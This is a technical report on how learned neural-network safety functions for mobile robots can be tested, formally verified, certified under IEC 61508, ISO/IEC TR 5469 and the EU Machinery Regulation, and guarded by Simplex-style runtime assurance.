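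Showing that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, by the same reasoning as for the test hours. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough to estimate the error rate per image, but 12 frames from one approach are not 12 independent images. Converting accuracy per image into a system rate is therefore useful for design, but it does not remove the need for long tests.

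### What a proof about a network establishes

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program tries to prove that the network meets the condition for every input in the set. The program does this by calculating bounds on each layer's values.

Take a toy network with two inputs. The distance to the nearest obstacle is x, in metres, and a steering signal s lies between −1 and 1. Two neurons feed one output, and the robot drives forward only if the output y is above zero:

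$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x+s), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x-s), \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - 2$$

The engineer wants to prove that the robot never drives forward when an obstacle is within 0.5 m, whatever the steering signal. With x between 0 and 0.5, each neuron can reach at most 1.5, so y is at most 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1. Because this bound is above zero, it doesn't rule out driving forward. The bound is too pessimistic because the two neurons reach 1.5 at opposite ends of the steering range, so they cannot both reach it at once.

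Splitting the range and trying again fixes this. When s is between 0 and 1, the first neuron can still reach 1.5, but the second can reach only 0.5, so y is at most 0. By symmetry, the other half gives the same result. The two halves cover every possible input, so this proves the property without testing any examples.

Real tools use tighter bounds than these, but the best ones also bound, split and bound again. Each split can double the number of cases, and a large network may need an enormous number of splits. Corsi and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

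A proof of this kind covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. But it doesn't cover inputs outside the set, and it relies on the assumption that the condition describes what safety requires.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

An annual competition compares verification tools on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, are below. "Refuted" means the tool found an input for which the property fails.

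| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Required advice across ranges of five flight measurements | 139 of 186 | 47 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after limited pixel changes | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after every pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 | 0 |
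| Reduced YOLO object detector | – | Object still found after limited pixel changes | 66 of 72 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 of 100 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after limited pixel changes | 0 of 45 | 36 |

The VGG16 result is impressive for the network's size, but StreamVLN, with seven billion parameters, is about fifty times larger. Architecture matters at least as much as size. StreamVLN is built on a transformer, and the vision transformers in the table have fewer than 80,000 parameters. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) finds that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks and often cannot analyze transformers and diffusion models.

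Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. That may be real progress, but ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty proof would be hard to spot. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. A certifier would therefore want evidence about the tool as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that other software can check.

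The bigger limitation is how narrow the properties are. Apart from the collision-advice networks, every entry in the table covers only small changes to particular images. In the indoor set, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A robot travelling at 1 m/s covers that distance in ten microseconds.

These properties also concern stability more than correctness. The two vision transformers label only about 60 percent of unaltered test images correctly. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. One classifier in the competition labels 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and for 66 percent, α,β-CROWN could prove that it keeps the right label under small pixel changes. For a version trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 percent.

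Attempting such proofs is still worthwhile because it can expose weaknesses that average accuracy does not show. In the traffic-sign results, the three networks recognised between 82 and 96 percent of German signs correctly, but in 36 of 45 cases the winning tool found a limited pixel change that altered the network's answer.

### Proofs with a camera in the loop

A safety function has to work over time, because each braking command changes what the camera sees next. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies this kind of feedback loop for a simulated car approaching a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and another turns that estimate and the car's speed into a braking command, 20 times a second.

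The verifier cannot calculate bounds on a real camera's images, so a third network replaces the camera. It generates an image from the car's distance and speed, plus a few inputs that represent image variation. The researchers divided all starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the images that the generator could produce, then the distance estimates, the braking commands and the car's next position and speed. It repeats this calculation for almost 12 seconds of driving. It can also work backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. This method accounted for more than half of the cells that the verifier proved safe.

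| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method had left 38 percent of the greyscale cells undecided. The large number of collision cells is mostly due to the car's braking limits rather than the network. In the car model, stopping from 30 m/s takes about 57 m even at full braking, and no controller could avoid the obstacle from roughly 31 percent of the starting area.

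However, the proof covers only the generated images, and no formal guarantee connects them to those from a real camera. If a camera produced an image that the generator cannot, the proof would not cover it. The complete greyscale proof uses an older generator that reproduces the scene poorly. Its images score 0.449 for structural similarity with held-out frames, where 1 is a perfect match. The newer colour generator scores 0.823, but its proof is unfinished. All the comparison frames came from a driving simulator.

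More accurate perception was also harder to verify. On the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues allowed about 10 GPU-hours to verify each of three distance estimators. The verifier proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million, the kind of architecture that vision-language models use. The attention network's distance errors were less than half as large, so a developer would have to choose between greater accuracy and more proofs.

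Even this benchmark has only two state variables and an obstacle that never moves. Adding the position and velocity of one walking person would bring the total to six variables. Dividing each variable into a hundred intervals would then give a trillion cells instead of ten thousand. Smarter division could avoid many of these cells, but a warehouse with several people is still far beyond what anyone has verified from camera images.

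### Why "stop for any person" is hard to prove

The verifier needs a precise description of its input set. For the toy network, "an obstacle within 0.5 m" was a range of values for x. For a camera, the engineer would have to define every combination of pixel values that shows a person within, say, 2 m, including people who are kneeling, carrying boxes or half hidden by a shelf. No known formula identifies those images, and a program that could identify them perfectly would already do the job of the person detector that the engineer wants to verify.

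In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally, that safety requirements concern objects, distances and how they change over time, while the network receives pixels. They argue that engineers should concentrate on the parts of the system for which they can state a checkable property, instead of trying to prove an entire large model correct.

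The proofs described above avoid the problem in ways that weaken their results. Proofs about pixel changes cover only images close to photographs that someone has already labelled, so they do not extend to a person in a new pose. An image generator can define a much larger set of images, but only of scenes it has learned to draw. If it has never produced a person lying on the floor, the verifier can complete its proof without checking that case.

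### Proofs over sensor readings

Corsi and colleagues avoid the problem with FEARL, a design that splits the policy in two so that the safety decision doesn't depend directly on the camera image. A large model reduces the image and the instruction to a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A very small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, uses that list and measurements such as lidar distances to choose the robot's movement.

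Only the small network is verified. As with the steering signal in the toy example, the property must hold for every possible list from the large model. Within the certified region, a misunderstood instruction or an imagined object should not lead to a forbidden movement. The large model can therefore be any size, and one version used SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model.

For indoor navigation with 11 lidar distances, the verifier certified 79 percent of the small network's input range with a custom large model and 91 percent with SmolVLA. It certified 83 percent for an outdoor robot that uses its own position and heading, and 99 percent in a simple two-dimensional test world. Outside the certified region, a separate program checks the chosen movement and replaces it if necessary.

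"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in the toy example. The verification method relies on sampling, and with the settings used, it establishes with 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified region is unsafe. The indoor robot chooses a movement every quarter of a second, or 14,400 times an hour. If its inputs were spread evenly over the whole range, the guarantee would allow about 57 unsafe choices an hour. The robot did far better than that in simulation, but a certifier could rely only on the guarantee, which is far weaker than one failure in a million hours.

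On a physical robot, the researchers recorded no collisions in 18 runs with the extra check and collisions in 27.8 percent of runs without it. This is encouraging, although with only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the check could still be as high as about 15 percent per run. The result also suggests that the check did more than the certificate to prevent collisions, because the small network was 77 percent certified in both cases.

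A property about distance, such as "do not drive forward when something is this close", is more useful than one about pixels because it covers people in any pose or clothing. But the proof assumes that the distances are right. If the lidar misses a glass door, the small network can satisfy this property and still drive the robot into the door. The cameras used by a policy such as StreamVLN do not supply a measured, safety-rated distance. Corsi and colleagues also exclude rules that depend on what an object is, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table.

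A few lines of conventional code in a safety controller could block forward movement at the same distance, so a sceptic could ask why a network should apply such a rule at all. Corsi and colleagues answer that a network which already obeys the rule is interrupted less often and so completes more of its tasks. Their results support this only in part. The extra check lowered the success rate from 73.1 to 71.3 percent with the custom indoor model, and from 80.1 to 68.2 percent with SmolVLA, where the certified share was larger.

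## Do the rules allow learned safety functions, and has one been certified?

Even if a manufacturer had convincing evidence that a network almost never fails to detect a person, a certifier would need a standard to judge it against, and a robot sold in Europe would also have to meet EU law. ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI. IEC 61508 mentions AI in one row of a table, and people interpret that row differently.

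### One row in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists software development techniques and grades each one at every SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The current edition, from 2010, includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the techniques for software architecture. *AI at work* (2021) explains that the standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1. From SIL 2 upwards, it is "not recommended".

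*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, treats the row as general advice against AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) interprets it the same way, on the grounds that AI may make it harder to show that software meets its specification, contains no design faults, behaves predictably and can be properly tested. Under this interpretation, learned person detection would be discouraged at PL d, which matches SIL 2.

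The row's title suggests that it covers only AI that corrects faults in a running system. Part 7 of the same standard even describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. Read literally, the row doesn't apply to a network that looks for people, because such a network doesn't correct faults. That would be little help to the network's developer, because the other rows are written for conventional code.

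Even where the row applies, a designer may still use the technique. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, and that a designer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the problem goes beyond any single row. Under IEC 61508, the SIL determines which measures against software faults a developer must apply, and the paper finds that such rules hardly suit machine learning. It instead proposes an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. This is more flexible, but without a fixed list of measures, more would depend on the certifier's judgement.

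### Three uses of AI and three classes

ISO and IEC took up the subject in a technical report, TR 5469, which they published in January 2024 as *Artificial intelligence* (2024). India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that stops the robot for people
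- conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, such as a laser scanner on a robot that a learned policy drives
- AI as a development tool, such as the language model that helped Huang and colleagues derive a stopping distance

It then offers an example of a classification scheme with two scales. Usage levels describe how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a robot |
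|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automatic decisions | A network that stops the robot for people |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network that reports camera faults |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that decides automatically | A language model that helps derive a stopping rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A language model that helps design a fault display |
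| C | Outside the safety functions, but able to affect them indirectly | A policy whose driving changes how often the scanner has to stop the robot |
| D | Outside the safety functions and unable to affect them | A network on a separate computer that sorts maintenance records |

Technology classes describe how well the safety of an AI technology can be assured with known methods. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no sufficient methods are known. The classes apply to individual elements of a system, so one product can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

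A developer's options depend on both the level and the class. At Levels A1 to C, a developer using a Class II element must apply existing risk reduction concepts and meet additional requirements suited to that level, while TR 5469 offers no adequate way to use a Class III element. At Level D, the class doesn't matter and the AI may continue to learn in service, but at all other levels it must finish learning before delivery.

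For Class II, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. At each stage, developers name the properties they want, choose methods to achieve them and set acceptance criteria. For a person detector, they might require training images of kneeling and partly hidden people, decide how to collect them and set a minimum number of each kind. An assurance case can then combine the results.

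An annex goes through the software tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row. Much of their content also applies to AI, including functional testing, version control and checks after every modification. Coding standards suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the trained model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

The annex also acknowledges that nobody can easily list every case a pedestrian detector must cover, such as someone in a wheelchair. Sensor standards such as IEC 61496 partly avoid this problem by defining detection as a certain number of pixels or measurement samples that return a value within a stated tolerance. A developer could use such a definition for a network that measures distance, but it would be less useful for a network that has to recognise people, because it covers only the measurement.

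### Where a navigation policy fits

A VLN policy that is a robot's only protection against hitting people is at Level A1, and its trained model probably belongs in Class III. TR 5469 notes that the learned parameters of neural networks are often too complex to understand, analyse and verify, and StreamVLN has seven billion of them. A small network with one narrow task, such as detecting whether anything is within 2 m, would be more likely to reach Class II.

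Adding a certified laser scanner takes the policy out of the safety function, but does not necessarily put it in Level D. TR 5469's example of Level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. This fits a navigation policy fairly well, because a policy that steers towards people triggers the scanner more often than one that keeps its distance. Taken literally, the scheme would then offer no accepted route for a Class III policy, even with a certified scanner. That is probably not the intention, since conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment is one of the three uses that TR 5469 covers.

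The designer can make a case for Level D by ensuring that the safety functions do not rely on the policy driving well. The demand rate, or how often the policy triggers a stop, still matters. Contactors wear a little with every stop, so their mean time to dangerous failure falls as stops become more frequent. A Category 2 circuit that relies on periodic tests also has to run them at a hundred times the demand rate. A test every 20 minutes is enough for a policy that causes one stop every 33 hours, but a policy that causes one every two minutes requires a test every 1.2 seconds.

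Both problems have a conventional solution. The designer can calculate for the worst plausible number of stops and add a simple counter that takes the robot out of service if the policy exceeds that number. The policy also must not be able to change the speed limits or mute the protective fields, as a mission program on the MiR600 can, because that would give it a direct influence on a safety function and rule out Level D.

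### Standards still in draft

IEC is adding these classes to the third edition of IEC 61508. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the scope of Part 1 now clarifies the position of AI, under the name "software technology class". Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC records that Part 3, on software, reached the final-draft stage in June. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

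BSI, the British standards body, opened an earlier draft of Part 1 for comment. Under that draft, the standard would apply to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. That provision doesn't mention Class III. A note adds that the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a buyer could learn nothing about the network's errors from an AI computer's SIL. BSI's published draft of Part 3 lists Classes II and III after Class I but doesn't explain how the standard applies to them.

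Unlike TR 5469, the technical specification TS 22440 will set requirements. Its first part covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Jelizaveta Konstantinova, writing for the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a draft presented at the 2026 European Robotics Forum. Under the draft, developers would analyse AI-specific faults, such as gaps in the training data, and measure performance statistically on representative data, with stated confidence levels. A monitor would then check for declining performance during operation.

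This would give statistical evidence a formal place in certification, but it would not make that evidence easier to collect.

The specification is not finished. Voting on the committee draft of its third part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The third edition of IEC 61508 could therefore be published before the specification that its treatment of Class II depends on.

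Standards for particular kinds of robot are also changing. ISO 13482 covers service robots, such as a hotel guide, and a new edition, titled *Robotics*, will replace the 2014 one. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and the draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026. ISO 26058-1, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, was only a working draft then. It excludes driverless industrial trucks, which ISO 3691-4 already covers, and robots that must actively balance, for which ISO is planning ISO 25785-1. ISO 26058-1 would therefore not cover the humanoid robot in the MEMVLN trials.

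The United States is further along. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the American series of safety standards for industrial mobile robots was completed in September with a part on the duties of companies that use the robots.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is law. This Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. For most machines, manufacturers may assess conformity themselves and then apply the CE marking. Annex I Part A lists the exceptions, for which an independent notified body must take part. Two of them concern machine learning:

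- Item 5 covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions.
- Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, where nobody has sold those systems separately.

A safety component can be software alone. Item 5 applies if a supplier sells a learned person detector to robot makers. Item 6 applies if a robot maker builds its own, and the notified body then has to assess only that system, not the whole robot. A VLN policy used with a certified scanner falls under neither item, because the scanner, not the policy, ensures the safety function.

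The notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's full quality system or inspect each unit. A manufacturer cannot avoid this assessment by following harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of conformity with the law), except for machines in Part B of the annex.

Under the Regulation, a category listed in Part A must present a serious potential risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. Both of these further conditions apply to learned safety functions today. The European Commission can also move categories between the two parts, so compulsory assessment could end once good standards exist.

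Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains the safety requirements for control systems. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

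Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must meet three more requirements. They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

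The limit on task and movement space applies beyond safety functions, so it could cover a VLN policy even when a certified scanner performs the safety function. Conventional software can enforce a boundary on a map, but the task is harder to define for a robot sold on its ability to follow any written instruction.

If a customer trained a policy further after the sale on demonstrations from its own site, as in MEMVLN, this could count as a "substantial modification", and the customer would take on the manufacturer's legal duties. But the definition is fairly narrow, so much ordinary fine-tuning would probably not qualify. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. That hazard or risk must also require either new protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine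 stable or strong enough.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly has it, but most networks stop learning before delivery and their weights then stay fixed.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that items 5 and 6 also cover these frozen networks, because their behaviour was learned. Intertek reasons that a frozen network still responds to situations its developers never programmed, and that its decisions are as hard to predict as those of a network that keeps learning. Intertek sells conformity assessment and AI assurance, so a broad reading would bring it business. But its argument about risk is sound, because a person detector that overlooks people in patterned coats is equally dangerous whether or not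 its weights change.

The wording favours the narrower reading. Annex III, as quoted by IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, requires manufacturers to consider hazards that are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life cycle. This sounds like change after delivery. "Self-evolving" is also an odd description of a model whose weights are fixed.

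But TR 5469 allows AI in a safety function only if it has finished learning, so a safety function that learns in service has no recognised technical route to approval. Under the narrow reading, items 5 and 6 would apply mainly to products that hardly anyone could justify selling, and would miss the frozen detectors that companies do sell. The broader reading therefore seems closer to the law's purpose, although a court might give more weight to the wording.

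Under either reading, the manufacturer must show that the safety function meets Annex III. The readings differ mainly in who checks the network. Under the narrow reading, the manufacturer may do this alone, at the risk that a market surveillance authority later disagrees.

The Commission's official guide could settle the matter in practice, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports on its progress. The editorial group first met in January 2025, and one of its five subgroups covers AI-based safety functions. In April 2026, the Commission's machinery experts decided that the guide should concentrate on cybersecurity and AI. On 5 November, the experts approved the first four chapters, which cover control system security, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet fully approved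 the draft on AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished. The complete guide was due by the end of 2026, weeks before the Regulation applies.

### Machinery under the amended AI Act

Until the summer of 2026, manufacturers also had to prepare for the EU's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI used as a safety component of machinery could count as high-risk because the Machinery Regulation was in Part A of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the regulation to Part B. IBF Solutions explains that AI in a machine is now no longer high-risk merely because the Machinery Regulation covers the product.

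It can still be high-risk because of its purpose, under the separate list in the Act's Annex III. Those obligations apply from 2 December 2027. For machinery safety, the EU plans instead to add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation, supported by new standards. The amendment spares manufacturers a double assessment, but until then the safety of AI in machinery is governed mostly by the Machinery Regulation's general wording.

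### What assessors have examined

In April 2025, Invanta announced a SIL 1 certification for a camera that detects people near machines (*Safer industry thanks to AI*). For their bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) built a prototype with the Swedish research institute RISE. Agility Robotics is using NVIDIA's safety platform, Halos for Robotics, in the human detection system of its humanoid robot Digit. These systems all detect or identify people, and none is an end-to-end policy that steers a robot.

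| System | Object of the assessment | Learned behaviour | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invanta NeuraSafe | Camera sensor | Extent of assessment not stated | Announced as complete, SIL 1 |
| Chalmers and RISE prototype | Network accuracy, in the students' own tests | Tested on the same people as in training | None |
| NVIDIA IGX Thor and Halos Core | Computer hardware and operating software | Not covered | Third-party assessments of the platform |
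| NVIDIA trailer loading | Safety concept | Extent of assessment not stated | TÜV Rheinland inspected the concept |
| Agility Digit | Safety software, AI components and cybersecurity | Part of the inspection | Not complete |

Invanta, a Czech company, sells the NeuraSafe camera for presses, crushers and robot lines. When the camera detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or sound an alarm. It is certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. SIL 1 matches PL b or c, so the camera would not be enough where personnel detection needs PL d. Invanta said it was working on higher levels.

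The announcement calls NeuraSafe the first certified camera sensor of its kind but does not name the certifier or describe the scope of the certification. It is therefore unclear how far the assessor tested the network on people in different poses, clothing and light, since the assessment could have concentrated on the electronics, the fault detection and the development process. A buyer would need the certificate and the safety manual to find out.

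### The Chalmers prototype

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson's system controls access to an area with a rotating machine. A small neural network identifies the person in front of the gate from camera images. Separate control logic unlocks the gate only if the network identifies an authorised person with at least 95 percent confidence. Otherwise the gate stays locked, which is a sensible safe default.

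The students derived their requirements from ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1 and ISO 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles. They analysed the risks, set a required performance level for each hazard, wrote an assurance case and stored a checksum for every training image. The network averaged about 97.5 percent accuracy over five training runs.

The target was for the gate to admit at most 1 percent of unauthorised people. With ten unauthorised attempts a year, that would be one wrongful entry in ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Even if the system met the target, this rate would be in the band for PL a, the lowest performance level.

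The tests could not confirm the target anyway. The dataset had 1,800 images, 300 of them in the "unknown" class, and about a tenth of the images were set aside for testing, which implies about 30 unknown test images. Even if the network made no errors on those, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate on unknown images is below about 10 percent. The dataset also contained only three people, and the unknown images included backgrounds, objects and noise. It therefore gives hardly any information about how the network would respond to a stranger's face, which is the case that matters for safety.

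The thesis acknowledges most of this. It describes the system as a conceptual demonstration rather than a certifiable product, and notes that it has no redundancy, fault diagnostics or independent monitoring. The thesis is useful because it shows that two students could follow the existing standards' documentation steps for a learned function, although producing the evidence those steps require was much harder.

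### NVIDIA Halos and Digit

Halos starts with NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, which has a "safety island", a separate processor with its own power supply and clock. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3. More than 22,000 safety mechanisms check the chip for faults. NVIDIA describes their diagnostic coverage as high but does not give a percentage. The Halos Core operating system collects the hardware errors and can separate safety software from AI software. NVIDIA says that TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have confirmed that its platform meets the relevant standards for vehicles and robots.

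These assessments address random hardware faults and errors in conventional software. They make it easier to build a safety function on the computer, but they do not cover a person detector that a customer runs on it.

NVIDIA's trailer-loading example uses learned perception for safety. An autonomous forklift often stops inside a trailer because its sensors detect the walls and cargo as obstacles. To avoid these stops, cameras around the loading area feed a neural network that tracks people and vehicles. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the network detects nobody in the loading area, conventional logic on the safety island mutes the forklift's own protection. When someone enters the area, the logic turns it back on.

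This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a conventional safety function limits what the AI can do. Here, if the network fails to detect a person, the system could switch off the protection that would have stopped the forklift. Under TR 5469, the network would be classed as Level A1. As the weakest subsystem, it would limit the PL of the whole chain, whatever the safety island's rating.

NVIDIA adds a monitor that restores the forklift's protection when a camera is blocked or the images differ from the training data, for example because a light has failed. This should catch some misses, but it may not catch those in ordinary-looking scenes. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, which is an earlier step than certifying a finished system with measured miss rates.

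Digit is going through a two-step certification process. NVIDIA's own accredited inspection laboratory first checks how Agility has integrated the Halos components, along with Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity. It checks these against standards including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, with TR 5469 as a further reference. Agility can then take NVIDIA's inspection certificate to an independent body, such as TÜV Rheinland or exida, for final certification.

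The first step saves work because the independent body does not have to assess the platform again. But NVIDIA has a commercial interest in products that use its computers, so the independent body's judgement of the human detection system will be more credible. According to NVIDIA's description, Digit has not reached that final step. A certificate for the human detection system would not by itself cover how Digit plans its tasks or moves.

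## How does runtime assurance pair a learned controller with a verified fallback?

Runtime assurance leaves the learned policy uncertified. The policy controls the robot while a monitor checks each command. If a command fails the check, a simpler fallback controller takes over while it can still keep the robot safe. The MiR600's personnel detection is a simple version, with a laser scanner as the monitor and the brakes as the fallback.

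The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast, complicated one. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The wrapper then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or its list is out of order, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct regardless of how the fast program was written.

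A robot's commands are harder to check, because no quick test shows whether turning left was the right way to the loading dock. Sha proposes checking only whether the fallback could still handle the resulting state. A policy can therefore take a wrong turn and keep control, but it loses control if it heads for a stairwell. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, but it should keep the aircraft within the limits that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

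### One control cycle

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, built a Simplex controller for a wheeled delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s. The robot must stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. The learned controller is a network trained by imitation, and the fallback is a conventional program that steers towards a point a little further along the path. Each cycle works like this:

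1. The learned controller proposes a speed and a turning rate.
2. The monitor predicts the robot's position and heading if it carries out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the predicted state lies in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can return the robot to the path without exceeding the 1 m limit.
4. If so, the command goes to the motors. If not, the fallback takes over.
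5. The fallback keeps control until the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path.

The recoverable region is smaller than the set of allowed states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor that waited for the robot to reach the edge of the allowed states would therefore switch too late.

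Engineers often calculate the region in advance. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, explains the original method, which uses a Lyapunov function. This is a measure, similar to energy, that keeps falling while the fallback is in control, so a robot that starts below a given level stays below it. The states below that level form an ellipsoid, and software finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the allowed states. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, instead uses functions whose zero level the system cannot cross while the fallback is in control.

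An ellipsoid usually leaves out some recoverable states, so the monitor switches earlier than necessary. Jäger and colleagues reduce this early switching by calculating a separate region for each range of path curvature. On the road, the monitor uses only the states that are recoverable on every upcoming bend.

The monitor can also simulate the fallback from the predicted state every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback then needs no proof of its own. The monitor stores the last escape route that passed its check, and the robot follows it if no new route passes. Even a neural network could propose the routes, since the proof covers the check and the safe place where each route ends.

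If the monitor returns control to the learned controller too early, the robot may jerk back and forth between the two controllers. Jäger and colleagues avoid this by setting the return level well inside the region. Other designs wait for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. The MiR600's two-second wait after its field clears has a similar effect.

### What the designer has to prove

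*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots and proves that a robot stays in its safe region, which contains only states the fallback can handle, if its parts meet certain conditions. The table combines those conditions with Sha's requirement that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part.

| Part | What the designer must show |
|---|---|
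| Learned controller | The range of commands it can send, but nothing about how well it chooses them |
| Monitor | It runs on schedule and switches whenever any possible command could take the robot out of the safe region within two monitoring periods |
| Fallback | It starts on time and keeps the robot in the safe region indefinitely |
| Return of control | After the handover, no possible command can take the robot out of the safe region within two monitoring periods |
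| Sensors and state estimation | Their errors stay within known limits |
| Computer | Faults in the learned software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback |

The monitor looks two periods ahead because the fallback also runs on a schedule. After the monitor switches, up to one more period can pass before the fallback sends its first command.

Because the policy is unproven, the monitor must allow for the worst command in the range, even one that a reasonable policy would never send. It therefore intervenes earlier than it would need to if the policy were proven.

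Desai and colleagues also require the fallback to eventually return the robot to a state where the learned controller can resume. This condition is meant to keep the robot working, and the safety proof doesn't depend on it. A fallback that only brakes may not meet it, because a robot that stops in front of a shelf can stay there until someone moves it.

### A stopping distance

For example, a wheeled robot might be travelling towards a shelf at 1.5 m/s. The fallback brakes at 2 m/s², starting 0.2 seconds after the switch. The robot covers 0.30 m before braking starts and another 0.56 m while braking, so it needs 0.86 m to stop.

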